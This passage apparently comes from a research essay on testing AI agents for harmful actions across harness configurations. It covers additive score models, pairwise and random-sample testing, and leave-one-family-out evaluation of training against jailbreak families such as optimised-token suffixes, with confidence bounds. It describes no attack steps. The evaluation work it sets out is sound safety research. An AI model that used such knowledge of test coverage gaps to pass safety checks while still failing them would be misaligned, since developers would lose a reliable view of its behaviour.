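The default and the 30 single changes then determine all million scores. But the developer has to add up the changes' effects on the score instead of checking whether each change looks safe alone. Suppose the default score is $-3$, so the agent takes a harmful action in 4.7% of runs. If one option for each of the ten choices adds 0.5 to the score, any one of these changes raises the rate to 7.6%, while all ten together raise it to 88%.

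The arithmetic also magnifies measurement error. The prediction for ten changes adds ten measured scores and subtracts nine times the default score. If the scores have independent errors, each with standard error $\sigma$, the prediction's standard error is $\sqrt{10 + 81}\,\sigma \approx 9.5\sigma$, so the default needs many more test runs than the others.

If pairs of choices interact but larger groups don't, the developer also needs to test the $45 \times 9 = 405$ double changes, for a total of 436 harnesses including the default. A smaller design can be used just to find pairs of options that cause failures. There are $45 \times 16 = 720$ pairs of options and each harness contains 45, so covering every pair takes at least 16 harnesses, and somewhat more in practice. This works if a bad pair causes a failure whatever the other eight options are. It can miss a failure that occurs only when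 three particular options are combined, or one that another option hides, for example by leaving the agent unable to call its tools.

Random sampling requires no assumption about how the choices interact. If a developer draws 300 of the million harnesses at random and none fails, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the million would fail. That could still be up to about 10,400 harnesses, and the bound doesn't cover harnesses that add an eleventh choice or a fifth option for an existing choice.

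### Leaving out one family at a time

For new kinds of change, no complete set exists to sample from. The closest substitute is to leave out one perturbation family at a time:

1. Sort the perturbations into families before training, and put close relatives together. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, tests six jailbreaks, but four of them append optimised tokens to the request. Leaving out just one of those four would test very little.
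2. Decide what counts as a failure, such as an attack success rate above 5%.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on all families except one, and choose every setting without looking at the missing family.
4. Test the copy on the missing family with new requests. Also measure how often it refuses harmless requests and whether it can still do ordinary tasks.
5. Compare it with a clean-prompt control, and with a copy trained on every family, which shows how much the missing examples would have helped.
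6. Repeat for each family and report every result, because an average can hide a complete failure.

Chua and colleagues trained on one bias and tested on eight, which is close to the reverse of leaving out one family. Leaving out one family better suits a developer who already has a long list and wants to know how well training will carry over to the next item. But it requires a training run for each family, and it evaluates the training procedure rather than the final model, which would normally be trained on all the families.

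Even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer draws $n$ families independently from some population in which a share $q$ causes failures. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Families tested, none failing | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
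| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With one failure among eight families, the limit rises to 47%. Testing more prompts within each family doesn't change $n$.

The formula is optimistic because the training runs share most of their data, so their results aren't independent, and, more importantly, because researchers don't pick families at random. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) formalises the general problem by treating requirements as draws from a distribution and analysing how many a learner must see to do well on the rest. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the observed requirements to the unobserved ones, and nobody has yet established such a connection for harnesses.

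A developer can at least keep the test families from influencing training by freezing the model first, then having an outside team write the families or waiting for new attacks and harnesses to appear. The choice of families still depends on what people think of, so the 31% limit doesn't strictly apply, but nobody can have tuned the model to pass these tests.
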